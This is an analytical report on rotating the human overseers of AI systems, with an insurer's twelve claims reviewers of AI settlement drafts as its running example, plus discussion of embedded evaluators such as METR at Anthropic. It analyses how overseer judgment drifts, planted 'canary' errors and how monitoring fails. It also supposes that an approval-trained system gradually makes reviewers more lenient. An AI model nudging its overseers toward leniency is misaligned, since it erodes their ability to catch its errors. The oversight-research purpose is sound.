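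In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to wander, partly because the eye makes tiny movements and has nothing to compare the light with. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used this illusion in 1936 to study how groups form norms. Forsyth's *Autokinetic Effect* reports that men who judged how far the light moved while alone each settled on their own range, anywhere from one to ten inches. Men who called out their estimates together converged on a shared figure, and they still relied on it when they later judged alone.

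Jacobs and Campbell (1961) used the same illusion to test whether a false norm could survive after everyone who had started it was gone. Most members of each small group were stooges who announced unrealistically large distances, and the real participants went along with them. After each round of estimates, one member left and an unsuspecting newcomer joined. Once all the stooges had gone, newcomers began to replace earlier newcomers. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that clear traces of the norm remained for about four or five replacements after the last stooge left. *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004) describes how the estimates gradually shrank back to normal.

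In a group of four, four or five replacements amount to slightly more than one complete change of membership, which takes the insurer three years. At that rate, a false norm would last three to four years after the last person who started it had left. It could last longer, because claims reviewers belong to an organisation. When Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment in 1977 with instructions that presented the group as an organisation, the norm passed to newcomers more faithfully.

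Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone cannot preserve an arbitrary belief. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, quote their reason, that newcomers keep making changes "in a natural direction". Each newcomer could see the light and moved the group's estimate slightly towards what they saw. Claims reviewers can open the claimant's file or look up the price of a repair, which is better evidence than a wandering light, so a false norm should fade faster among them. But unlike the stooges, who left for good, the AI system stays and proposes the same kind of settlement to every new reviewer.

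How long a mistake lasts depends heavily on how much newcomers defer to their colleagues. Suppose all twelve reviewers accept offers that are 10% too low, and each replacement arrives with an accurate idea of a fair offer but moves part of the way towards the average view of the other eleven. If nothing else changes anyone's mind, the team's average error is:

| How far newcomers move towards their colleagues | After 3 years | After 6 years |
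|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 80% of the way | 7.0% | 4.6% |

Staggered replacement and overlap let newcomers learn from veterans, which passes on mistakes as well as expertise. A team of twelve reviewers can therefore keep making the same error after three years, even though none of the original members is left. Replacing all twelve on the same day with people who never met them would remove the error, but the team would also lose everything useful it knew.

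### Which habits last

Some habits pass to newcomers more easily than others. Weick and Gilfillan (1971) taught groups a strategy for solving a task and then gradually replaced the members. Caldwell and Eve report that an effective strategy passed intact through several generations, while newcomers quickly dropped a more complicated one. If the same is true of claims reviewers, rotation could remove good habits and leave bad ones. Opening the original file for every tenth draft takes effort, and the habit may disappear within a few replacements. Approving any draft that cites the right clause of the policy is quick and usually works, so that habit could last for many years.

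Habits also last longer when people can't tell how well they are doing. Caldwell and Eve asked people to build the tallest tower they could from dry spaghetti and modelling clay, and paid them by height. Each person first saw photographs of the two previous towers in their chain of five builders. The researchers had built the first two towers in each chain, using one of two designs. They told half the chains that they would test every tower's structure for five minutes before measuring it. There were no tests, but these builders believed that a new design might collapse and cost them money.

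The third, fourth and fifth builders in a chain never saw the original towers. When they expected tests, their towers still shared an average of 2.2 of the original's four main features, compared with about 1.25 when they didn't expect tests. People also copied the worse of the two designs as faithfully as the better one. The study analyzed only 18 chains, but its results fit the idea that people copy more when they can't predict the result of doing something different.

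People who review claims are in much the same position as the builders who expected tests. They seldom learn whether an approval was right, and an unusual decision may bring a complaint that an ordinary one would not. Telling reviewers promptly about reopened claims and known mistakes could therefore help newcomers drop a bad habit, even if nobody leaves.

### How old habits reach new reviewers

Newcomers probably inherit the most through training by veterans. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which successive pairs of players earned something only if both players chose the same one of two options, though each preferred a different one. Pairs that received advice from the pair before them settled into long-lasting conventions. Among pairs that saw only a record of what earlier pairs had chosen and earned, choices kept fluctuating. A veteran's explanation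 may therefore influence a new reviewer more than a record of past decisions does.

Baum and colleagues had groups of four students choose between two kinds of anagram, one of which paid more at once but was followed by a wait. Every twelve minutes, a newcomer replaced one member. Veterans explained the choice to newcomers, sometimes accurately and sometimes with what the researchers classed as "mythology". When the wait was three minutes, all six groups strongly preferred the option that earned more overall by the fourth generation. So the insurer should let veterans teach newcomers, but it could check what they teach.

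Written guidelines can change as people pass them on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), participants read that purple berries were unsafe for an imaginary people called Hibbles. They then summarised this the way a member of another people, the Glerks, might explain it to a child, and later participants worked from earlier summaries. In the first generation, about 9% told Glerks not to eat the berries. By the fourth, 44% did, although the berries were dangerous only to Hibbles. An insurer might similarly tell reviewers to check water damage claims closely because one version of the system misreads policy limits. After a few rewrites, that reason might be lost, and reviewers would keep checking water damage claims closely after the fault had moved to fire claims. Guidelines would be easier to correct if they included the reason for them and the date of the system they describe.

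Newcomers learn from past decisions what the organisation counts as success. Levitt and March (1988) argue that organisations change in response to how they interpret their history, and particularly to whether results met their targets. If the insurer's main target is quick settlement, five years of hasty approvals will look like a good record. New reviewers who use those approvals as precedents will learn to approve hastily too.

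The AI system also passes on earlier reviewers' preferences, and not only through its summaries of past decisions. If the developer trains the system on reviewers' verdicts, the preferences of reviewers who left years ago remain in the training data, and its drafts still suit them. Rotation doesn't remove those verdicts. The developer could give old verdicts less weight, but that would also reduce the influence of any good judgment they contain.

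Scoring reviewers on how often they agree with their colleagues would make all of this worse. Organisations use such scores to find careless reviewers, but a newcomer who notices a mistake that the other eleven miss will also score badly. Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, model groups whose members all have the same natural leaning towards some behaviour. If people only copy the majority, the group's behaviour eventually comes to reflect that leaning, whatever tradition it started with. An arbitrary tradition can last if people are also rewarded for following it or penalised for breaking it. Jacobs and Campbell's findings fit this, since nobody in their dark room lost anything by giving a lower estimate.

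But dropping the agreement scores might not be enough. *A norm about harvest division*, a study of Derung farmers in China, found that the wish to follow tradition sustained a norm without social policing. Newcomers to the insurer may likewise follow established practice because it saves them from working out every case.

A group can also pass on its attitude to disagreement. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which colleagues see someone question a procedure but can't see why. They read the question as diligence if many people ask questions, and as opposition if few do. When they read it as opposition, they stop cooperating with the person who asked, and even fewer people speak up. Under certain conditions, the model has two stable outcomes, one with frequent questioning and one with little. With staggered replacement, newcomers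 join whichever culture already exists. At an insurer, for example, one sceptical recruit might achieve nothing, while three or four arriving together could make objections normal.

An inherited pattern can be hard to escape if it affects what people earn. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) illustrates this with a simulation of trading agents. Each agent was better at either chopping or mining, and at first their skills were linked to a visible group label. The researchers replaced a fifth of the agents at a time with new ones whose skills were unrelated to the label, and finally replaced the agent that ran the market. By then no original agent remained, but the population earned much less than before because old expectations had kept pushing agents into work that didn't suit them.

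### What an organisation can learn from newcomers

Newcomers can also correct an organisation's beliefs, if they have not yet absorbed them. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) showed this with a simulation that researchers still build on. The simulated reality consists of 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact, which can be right, wrong or neutral. The organisation also has a "code", the beliefs written into its rules and routines, which starts out neutral on every fact.

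In every period, two kinds of learning take place:

1. Wherever a person's belief differs from the code, the person adopts the code's belief with probability p₁. A neutral entry in the code has no effect.
2. The code moves towards the majority view of those people who are right about more facts than the code is. A second probability, p₂, sets how readily it does so.

Nobody checks reality directly. Knowledge improves only because the code changes to match the beliefs of the people who happen to know more, and everyone else adopts the code. Eventually the code matches the beliefs of all fifty people on every fact, and learning stops, even if some of those beliefs are false. If people adopt the code slowly, the organisation ends up knowing more, because those who are right about something keep their view long enough for it to enter the code.

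March then let people leave. In each period, every member had the same chance of being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. A moderate rate of replacement improved the code if members absorbed it quickly, but replacement made the code worse if they absorbed it slowly, because people left before they had learned much. The recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced, but they helped because their beliefs were different and some of those beliefs happened to be better than the code. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds more features of real organisations to the simulation, also found that low turnover helps and partly offsets the harm from absorbing the code too fast.

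Turnover mattered most when reality kept changing. March gave each fact a 2% chance of switching in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than chance, because people who all agreed had no way to notice that they were out of date. When 10% of members left in each period, the code stayed moderately accurate indefinitely. An AI system also keeps changing if its developer updates it every few months, so reviewers who all know where last year's version went wrong may agree with one another and miss the new faults.

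But the simulation supports rotation only under conditions that the insurer may not meet. Turnover improved the code but lowered what the average member knew, and individual reviewers, not the code, decide whether to approve drafts. The insurer would gain only if it used newcomers' objections to improve its guidelines and the better guidelines made up for less experienced reviewers. The code also improves only by drawing on people who are right more often than it is, and an organisation can't always tell who they are. Without an independent test, such as drafts with planted errors, the insurer might mistake a newcomer's correct objection for inexperience.

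March's results also suggest varying how newcomers learn. An organisation with a mix of fast and slow learners did better than one where everyone learned at the average speed of that group. The insurer could train some recruits beside a veteran from the start and let others work from the policy and the claimant's file for a few months first.

March also assumed that recruits arrive with random beliefs, and he warned that recruits whose beliefs were closer to the code would be much less useful. If every qualified claims handler has learned the work with a similar AI system, each replacement will already believe most of what the insurer's team believes.

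### Individual drift and shared drift

An overseer's error can be split into three parts:

error = c(t) + u(tenure) + noise

Here *c(t)* is shared drift, the change that everyone available for the job has undergone by date *t*. Individual drift, *u*, comes from a person's own time in the job, so it is zero on their first day. Noise is everything else that makes one reviewer differ from another. Rotation brings *u* back towards zero but does not change *c*.

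Suppose reviewers accept offers that are too low. Each year in the post adds 2 percentage points to a reviewer's error. Wider use of AI adds 1 point a year to everyone's, including people who have never worked for the insurer. Individual reviewers also differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Five years after these changes began, the insurer could have any of the following teams:

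| Team | Shared drift | Individual drift | Average error | Chance variation in the team's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same twelve reviewers throughout | 5 | 10 | 15 | 1.7 |
| Twelve, with one replaced every three months | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1.7 |
| Twelve hired today | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 1,200 hired today | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.2 |

In this example, rotation removes nearly half of the total error, which would make it well worth doing. But no hiring policy brings the error below 5 points, and five years later a completely new team would start 10 points too low. Employing 1,200 people instead of twelve makes the average more precise but not more accurate. Comparing newcomers with veterans reveals only *u*, because both groups have the same *c*, which cancels out.

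Mistakes that newcomers inherit from colleagues fall between the two. Everyone at the insurer may share them, but a reviewer from another company would not. Hiring from outside can therefore help with these mistakes, but not with *c*.

Shared influence also reduces the value of a term limit. In the earlier example with slow influence, a limit was worthwhile only because a replacement started free of the system's influence. If newcomers arrive with some of that influence, replacing a veteran removes only the difference between the two. Once newcomers arrive with more than about 58% of the influence a veteran ends up with, no term limit is worthwhile, because their remaining independence doesn't make up for what the insurer loses from their inexperience.

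Reviewers can also share errors on particular drafts without drifting in one direction. If the errors of n reviewers have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of r, the variance of their average error is r + (1 − r)/n times that of one reviewer. With a correlation of 0.3, twelve reviewers are as good as 2.8 independent ones, and adding more could never make them better than 3.3. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites research on "algorithmic monoculture", which found that decision-makers who rely on the same model can make correlated errors. If the insurer gave its reviewers an AI assistant built on the same model as the system they oversee, their errors could become more correlated, and the insurer could lose much of the benefit of having twelve reviewers.

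### Signs that AI use changes whole populations

The clearest evidence of a population-wide change is in word choice. ChatGPT uses some words, such as "delve", much more often than people did before it appeared. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found these words becoming more common in spontaneous speech, where people aren't reading AI-written text aloud. ChatGPT might have picked up words that were already becoming fashionable, so the researchers repeated their analysis with false launch dates. They found that the change in speech was specific to the real date.

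*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found that unscripted spoken English had moved towards AI word choices, but only moderately and for some words. The increase was much sharper in writing, probably because people use AI tools to write. The paper is more cautious about the cause, and says that establishing it would require following individual speakers for years and recording how much AI-generated language each encountered. That is difficult now that people use many models. Later versions of ChatGPT also use "delve" less than people do, so the words to look for keep changing.

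Evidence about ideas and opinions is more relevant to oversight than evidence about vocabulary, because a person can say "delve" without thinking any differently about a fire claim. *Technohybridism* (2026) brings together several findings about ideas and opinions. Doshi and Hauser found that when writers had access to AI ideas, readers judged their stories more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found the same loss of variety when people used ChatGPT to generate ideas. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Jakesch and colleagues had people write with a model that favoured one side of a debate, which changed both the arguments they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

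These experiments measured people while they used AI or shortly afterward. They show how a population could converge if everyone used similar systems, but not that it has. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer that combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but reliable average loss of variety in ideas. The loss was larger in tasks that restricted what people could suggest than in open-ended ones. Claims reviewers might therefore converge more than story writers, since the policy and the facts allow only a few reasonable outcomes, but none of this research measured professional verdicts.

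Some convergence may be only superficial. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers often have to pick an arbitrary starting number for a random process, and more and more of them chose 42, a long-standing joke from Douglas Adams's novel that AI systems seem to have reinforced. Burtch also compared submissions to the same contest and found that the wording of the code had become more alike, but the approaches to the problem had not.

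The contest is the best evidence against assuming that people who write alike also think alike. But contestants have good reason to keep their own approaches, because they compete with one another and are scored on their results. The results from the spaghetti towers suggest that people copy less when they can predict how well their work will do. Claims reviewers get little feedback and gain nothing by being different, so their judgments could converge even if contestants' strategies did not.

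The make-up of a group may also affect how much AI changes its opinions. In a simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that AI models that took no side influenced opinion more in groups of similar people than in mixed groups. The paper suggests that even a neutral model brings a new view into a group whose members mostly repeat one another's opinions. If so, AI could widen the range of views in a uniform team instead of narrowing it. The result needs testing on real people, but it gives the insurer a reason to recruit reviewers from different backgrounds as well as recruiting often.

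Shared drift among overseers is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured its size. The drift will probably grow as the workforce changes. Someone the insurer hires ten years from now, unlike its first twelve reviewers, may have studied with an AI tutor, trained on AI drafts and never settled a claim alone.

### When a shared change is learning

So far *c* has stood for an error, but people can also change their minds together because they have learned something. Suppose an AI system's drafts keep citing good medical evidence that a certain neck injury can last more than a year, and reviewers at every insurer start paying for longer treatment as a result. A reviewer who had never used AI would seem independent but would be out of date. Moral judgments could change in the same way, for example if drafts that repeatedly mention why a claim was late convince reviewers that it is unfair to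 penalise people who were in hospital. An insurer that treated every departure from its old verdicts as an error would bring back its old mistakes.

The insurer can often find out who was right on a question of fact by following up injured claimants or comparing its offers with builders' invoices. It has no similar way to settle whether a rule is fair. It could ask reviewers for their reasons, but the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI system's reasons can persuade people without being accurate. The reviewers' reasons are therefore evidence of learning only if they hold up when checked against sources other than the AI system.

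Another useful check is whether a different system would have led people to a different view. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, it often would have. If the whole industry had used the rule-based model from those experiments, its reviewers might now agree about rules, but their agreement would mostly reflect which product had sold best. Similarly, "delve" declined in later versions of ChatGPT because of a company's decision about its product, not because of a discovery about English.

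Someone defending the shared change could reply that people's views have always depended on which teachers and books they came across, and that a sound argument is still sound if a person found it by chance. That is correct, so the fact that people learned a view from a particular AI system doesn't prove it wrong. But if a thousand reviewers learned the view from the same system, their agreement supports it little more than one reviewer's would.

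The insurer has more reason to distrust a shared change among its reviewers if it leads them to accept more of the AI system's drafts than if it makes them harder to satisfy. A system whose training rewards approval will tend to produce whatever makes approval easier, so the reviewers may have become more lenient through the system's influence rather than through learning. To notice a change in either direction, the insurer needs people or records that the system has not influenced, such as verdicts from before it bought the system.

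## Building and testing a rotation scheme for AI overseers

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotation as one way to keep the supervisors of AI agents alert, and other researchers have discussed it for the outside evaluators who now work inside AI companies. Neither group sets out a full scheme, so the insurer with twelve claims reviewers would have to build one from these proposals and the experience of other occupations, and then test it.

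### Rotation after missed mistakes

Mitchell and colleagues suggest alternating AI-assisted and unassisted work. The insurer could do this by having each reviewer spend one day in ten settling claims from the file, without seeing a draft. It would then need 13.3 reviewers instead of 12 to keep up with the drafts, although reviewers would also settle claims on their unassisted days. This helps skill more than judgment, because reviewers still spend nine days in ten with the system. It may not be enough even for skill, since the Polish doctors alternated in a similar way and their unaided results still fell.

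Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's output. If an overseer misses them, the organisation can order a break, a rotation or retraining. This works even when overseers can't tell that their own judgment has slipped. The researchers also list warning signs that take less effort to collect, such as reviews that get shorter while approvals stay level, or a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. They support these measures with earlier research but do not test them.

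A single missed error is weak evidence that a reviewer's judgment has slipped, because good reviewers miss some too. Suppose a good reviewer catches 80% of planted errors and one who has slipped catches 60%. The insurer plants 20 errors a month in each reviewer's queue and flags for investigation anyone who catches 13 or fewer. It would flag 75% of the reviewers who had slipped, but also 9% of the good ones. Even if all twelve reviewers were good, it would flag about one of them every month. If it waited for two bad months in a row, it would flag fewer than 1% of the good reviewers and 56% of those who had slipped.

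The insurer would also need to find out why a reviewer had missed the errors. If a week off restores their results, the reviewer was probably tired. If they also do badly on files without a draft, they may need practice. Rotation makes most sense for a reviewer who is rested and does well without drafts but accepts bad ones.

Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody thought to plant. If the person who writes them has come to share the system's standard for a fair settlement, the planted drafts won't include the kind of unfairness that reviewers no longer notice. Scheduled rotation doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, so the insurer has reason to use both.

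### Evaluators inside AI companies

Embedded evaluation began very small. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first case, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident. METR then returned to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the study took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people.

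The six METR employees who now have access at Anthropic use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that evaluators' access will be ongoing, but that promise doesn't specify how long any one evaluator may stay. The time limits on the OpenAI pilots don't either, because they apply to projects rather than people.

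Evaluators have also gained more freedom to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier METR review, although it removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish without the company's approval, but that it can still require some redactions.

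Redactions can leave outsiders with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose the removal and share its main conclusions. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined by letter to provide the unredacted report. White described the missing information as commercially sensitive and accepted that its absence makes METR's work hard to verify.

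This gives rotation a purpose it doesn't have at the insurer. If the public can't see the evidence, a second evaluator with the same access is one of the few people who could find out that the first had been too lenient. The Argentine loan officers became more honest when they expected a successor to see their files, and evaluators might too. The company would have to keep the first evaluator's notes and unredacted findings and let the successor read them.

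Charnock and colleagues note that earlier papers, including one by Brundage and colleagues, argued for borrowing from industries with on-site inspection but did not work out what this would involve for AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews, to limit familiarity and capture, and observe a cooling-off period before joining a company they assessed or one of its competitors. In their view, rotation disrupts continuity, because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems, and it requires more evaluators than may exist. Cooling-off periods restrict careers and could make recruitment harder.

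Suppose four AI companies each host six evaluators, who serve for two years and then take a year off from all such work. Filling the 24 posts would take 36 qualified people. If evaluators could move straight to another company, 24 would be enough, but each would arrive as a newcomer. If learning took as long as in the earlier model of tenure, it would reduce the value of each term by about an eighth. The evaluators would also keep any outlook the companies share.

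When there are too few evaluators to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' coworkers who don't work inside the company review the findings periodically. Their final recommendations include editorial control, disclosure of conflicts and no significant commercial ties, but not rotation. They also recommend continuous assessment so that evaluators can follow changes as they happen, which could mean the same evaluators stay for years.

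Outside colleagues haven't befriended the company's engineers, so they may well question something the embedded team has come to accept. But they can only review what they are allowed to see. Charnock and colleagues also discuss keeping sensitive documents on site, and a colleague who reads only the embedded team's summary can't tell what the team left out. The reviewers would therefore need to visit and choose for themselves which records to open. They would still work for the same organisation as the embedded team and have the same interest in being invited back.

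### When the people change but the organisation stays

METR has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly over the years, according to the list of evaluations in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which goes back to March 2023. If METR replaced all six of its people at Anthropic, it would be like an audit firm changing the partner on an audit. The new evaluators might take a fresh look, but METR's relationship with the company would stay the same.

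METR takes no payment for these assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced some of its decisions, including which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Rotating individuals would not remove the pressure to stay on good terms with companies, because a new employee would face it from the first day.

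In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges's reasons are that METR has too few staff, that it isn't independent, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

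Rotation could weaken the social ties if replacements came from outside this circle, but it wouldn't change Anthropic's power to end the arrangement, and it might make the staffing worse. The criticism is fair when METR is compared with bank supervisors, who have legal powers that METR lacks. But an evaluator who can't compel a company to do anything may still find faults and publish them, as METR has.

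Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of these risks is too young for anyone to rely on evaluators' private judgment, and that the evidence itself should be public. If outsiders could check the evidence, evaluators' friendships would matter less. However, Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report show how far the companies are from allowing this.

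Hiring from a different organisation may not bring in a different outlook either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Whether or not those ties distort anyone's judgment, replacing one member of the movement with another would do little to test the beliefs they share.

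Evaluators can also have a reason to please a future employer. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The rules cover evaluators who work for the company while assessing it, but not those who recently left it or are discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures that one evaluator in the autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years. Shorter terms could make this problem worse, because evaluators who know their post is ending have more reason to look for the next one.

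### A scheme for the twelve reviewers

The insurer has more control over its reviewers than anyone has over METR's relationship with Anthropic. It could adopt these rules:

| Decision | Rule | Failure it guards against | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of term | At least 18 months, at most 5 years, 3 years on average | Influence that grows slowly | Skilled people leave |
| Timing | Replace two reviewers every six months | Losing everyone who remembers past decisions | Newcomers join a team with settled habits |
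| Who leaves | A lottery among those who have served 18 months | Managers removing awkward reviewers | Reviewers can't plan their careers |
| Who joins | A lottery among candidates approved by the internal auditors | The developer or a claims manager choosing someone lenient | The best candidate may lose |
| Who reads which draft | Random choice within each type of claim | Difficult drafts going to lenient reviewers | Less use of individual expertise |
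| Training | A month of closed claims with known outcomes, before meeting the team | Newcomers copying veterans' verdicts | A month's pay for little output |
| Overlap | A month beside the departing reviewer | Losing knowledge that nobody has written down | More pay, and some bad habits pass on |
| Cooling-off | A year before returning or joining the developer | Leftover influence, and jobs as rewards | Harder recruitment |

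The best term in the earlier model was about seventeen months if influence grew slowly, but no limit was useful if it grew quickly. The insurer doesn't know which is true. If it thought the two cases equally likely, a three-year term would be worth 0.42 on average, only slightly better than eighteen months (0.39) or no limit (0.40).

Replacing two people every six months gives the same average tenure as replacing one every three months. Two newcomers may find it easier than one to question the team's habits. Pairs also allow a simple experiment. After the first month, a coin toss could decide which newcomer works beside a departing veteran and which spends another month with closed claims and the list of precedents. If, in pair after pair, the one who worked with the veteran then approves more of the same drafts, the veterans are probably passing on their leniency.

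The departure lottery keeps a manager from using rotation to get rid of a reviewer who rejects too much. It also makes tenure partly random, which will help the insurer compare reviewers who have served for different lengths of time. About a fifth of reviewers would never be drawn and would leave at the five-year limit. The others would always know that a successor might soon open their files, although nobody has shown that an uncertain date works better than a fixed one. To make the threat real, each newcomer should judge 100 of the departing reviewer's approvals again, mixed with other people's and with the original verdicts hidden. This takes two days at the usual speed.

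Training newcomers on known outcomes is hard because many claims have no outcome that shows who was right. For those claims, the newcomer should see the reasons on both sides as well as the team's verdict. Building a set of 100 closed claims at two hours each would take one person more than five weeks, and someone would have to replace the claims as prices and policies changed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should oversee it, and the same principle applies to choosing successors. A claims manager with a target for quick settlements has a reason to prefer reviewers who approve quickly, even without any contact with the developer. The internal auditors have no such target, and the lottery limits the harm if one of them has a favourite. The auditors should still set a demanding entry test, because wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists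 much more easily than very experienced ones.

Four reviewers leave each year, so if they all returned after a one-year cooling-off period, sixteen people could fill the twelve posts indefinitely. But a closed group of sixteen would soon resemble the standing body of jurors that Bentham complained about, so the insurer should fill perhaps half of the vacancies with people who have never served. The four who are away also need work that restores their skill, so the insurer would have to reserve some claims for people to settle without AI, which is slower. This work would also give the insurer a place to train recruits and a group of working claims handlers whom the system isn't currently influencing.

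Making reviewers wait a year after leaving before they can work for the developer isn't enough on its own, because a reviewer can soften their verdicts while hoping for a job offer. Reviewers should report any approach from the developer at once and stop reviewing its drafts while talks continue.

Two months of training and overlap for each of four recruits a year would add eight months of pay to the usual 144. If each reviewer also worked one day in ten unassisted and received 20 planted errors a month, the insurer would need slightly more than fourteen full-time people to do the work of twelve. The unassisted days account for most of the increase, though reviewers would still settle some claims on those days.

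### What a gap between newcomers and veterans means

To find out whether long service changes reviewers, the insurer can give newcomers and veterans the same drafts, some sound and some with planted errors. It should use copies of closed claims, so that nobody's payment depends on the test, and keep the reviewers' verdicts out of the system's training data.

Shared drift cancels out of this comparison, but a gap can reflect differences in skill as well as individual drift. If newcomers and veterans both catch 60% of the errors, the veterans may not have changed at all, or experience may have raised their rate by 15 percentage points while the system's influence lowered it by the same amount. An insurer that saw no gap and concluded that the system had no influence could be badly wrong.

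The sound drafts help to separate leniency from lost ability. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions made under uncertainty, a person's ability to tell two things apart is separate from their readiness to say yes. For example:

| Reviewers | Wrong drafts rejected | Sound drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 60% | 10% |
| Veterans who have become more lenient | 46% | 5% |
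| Veterans who have become less able | 46% | 10% |

Both groups of veterans miss the same number of errors. The first group can tell good drafts from bad as well as the newcomers can, but needs more convincing before it rejects one. The second group has become worse at telling them apart. The calculation assumes that the suspiciousness of drafts follows a bell curve, which may not be true of real claims, so the insurer should treat the result as a clue.

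If veterans settle claims better than newcomers when working without drafts but do no better when checking them, the drafts are probably misleading them. If the veterans' unaided settlements have also moved towards what the system would propose, their idea of a fair settlement may have changed. Each recruit should settle a set of files before first seeing the system, because the insurer can't get that baseline later.

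The same files can reveal shared drift if the insurer keeps them for long enough. The insurer could compare the recruits of 2031 with those of 2026, both tested before their first day with the system, so time in the post couldn't explain a difference. Changes in the law, in repair costs or in the kind of person who applies for the job still could. The insurer could remove the effects of law and repair costs by asking the 2031 recruits to apply the 2026 policy and prices, but it would have to watch for changes in who applies.

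### How many reviewers a test needs

Suppose the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the shares of planted errors that newcomers and veterans catch, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. If every verdict were independent, it would need about 392 verdicts from each group, so six newcomers and six veterans would be enough if each reviewed 66 planted errors.

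But verdicts from the same person are not independent, because some people are simply better at catching errors. If individual catch rates have a standard deviation of *s*, and each person sees *m* planted errors, the number of reviewers needed in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s² + p(1 − p)/m] / d²

Here *p* is the share of errors that people catch and *d* is the difference to detect. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two chosen risks. With *s* at 10 points, *p* near 50%, *m* at 100 and *d* at 10 points, this gives

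15.68 × (0.01 + 0.0025) / 0.01 = 19.6

The insurer would need 20 newcomers and 20 veterans. Planting more errors would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number the insurer would need 16 people in each group. With six people in each group and 66 errors apiece, it could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

Giving a newcomer 100 planted errors is also difficult in practice. At 20 a month this takes five months, by which time the person is no longer new. Planting all 100 in two weeks would put an error in one draft in five, and reviewers would soon realise that this was unusual.

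Comparing each reviewer with their own earlier results needs fewer people, because differences in natural ability cancel out. If individual changes also have a standard deviation of 10 points, about twelve reviewers, each tested on 100 planted errors at the start and end of their term, would be enough, or slightly more after a correction for small samples. The insurer has twelve reviewers, but it would have to wait for their terms to end, and the measured change would still combine the effects of learning, influence and anything else that happened in the meantime. Showing everyone the same stored drafts both times would reduce the effect of the developer's updates, though reviewers might remember some of the drafts.

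### Assigning terms at random

A randomised trial could show whether a term limit improves oversight overall, though it would not separate skill from influence. The insurer would randomly assign each post either a fixed term or no limit, then compare how many planted errors reviewers in each group caught. It should include the results from every post, not just those of reviewers who stay, because if sceptical reviewers quit early, those who remain could seem to have grown more lenient.

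Twelve posts are too few for this trial, but several insurers could run it together, or an AI company could run it among the hundreds of people who rate its models' answers. The best comparison would be between a short term and no limit, because two limits may differ less in their effects. If the difference between eighteen months and three years were only three points, detecting it would take about eleven times as many people as detecting a ten-point difference.

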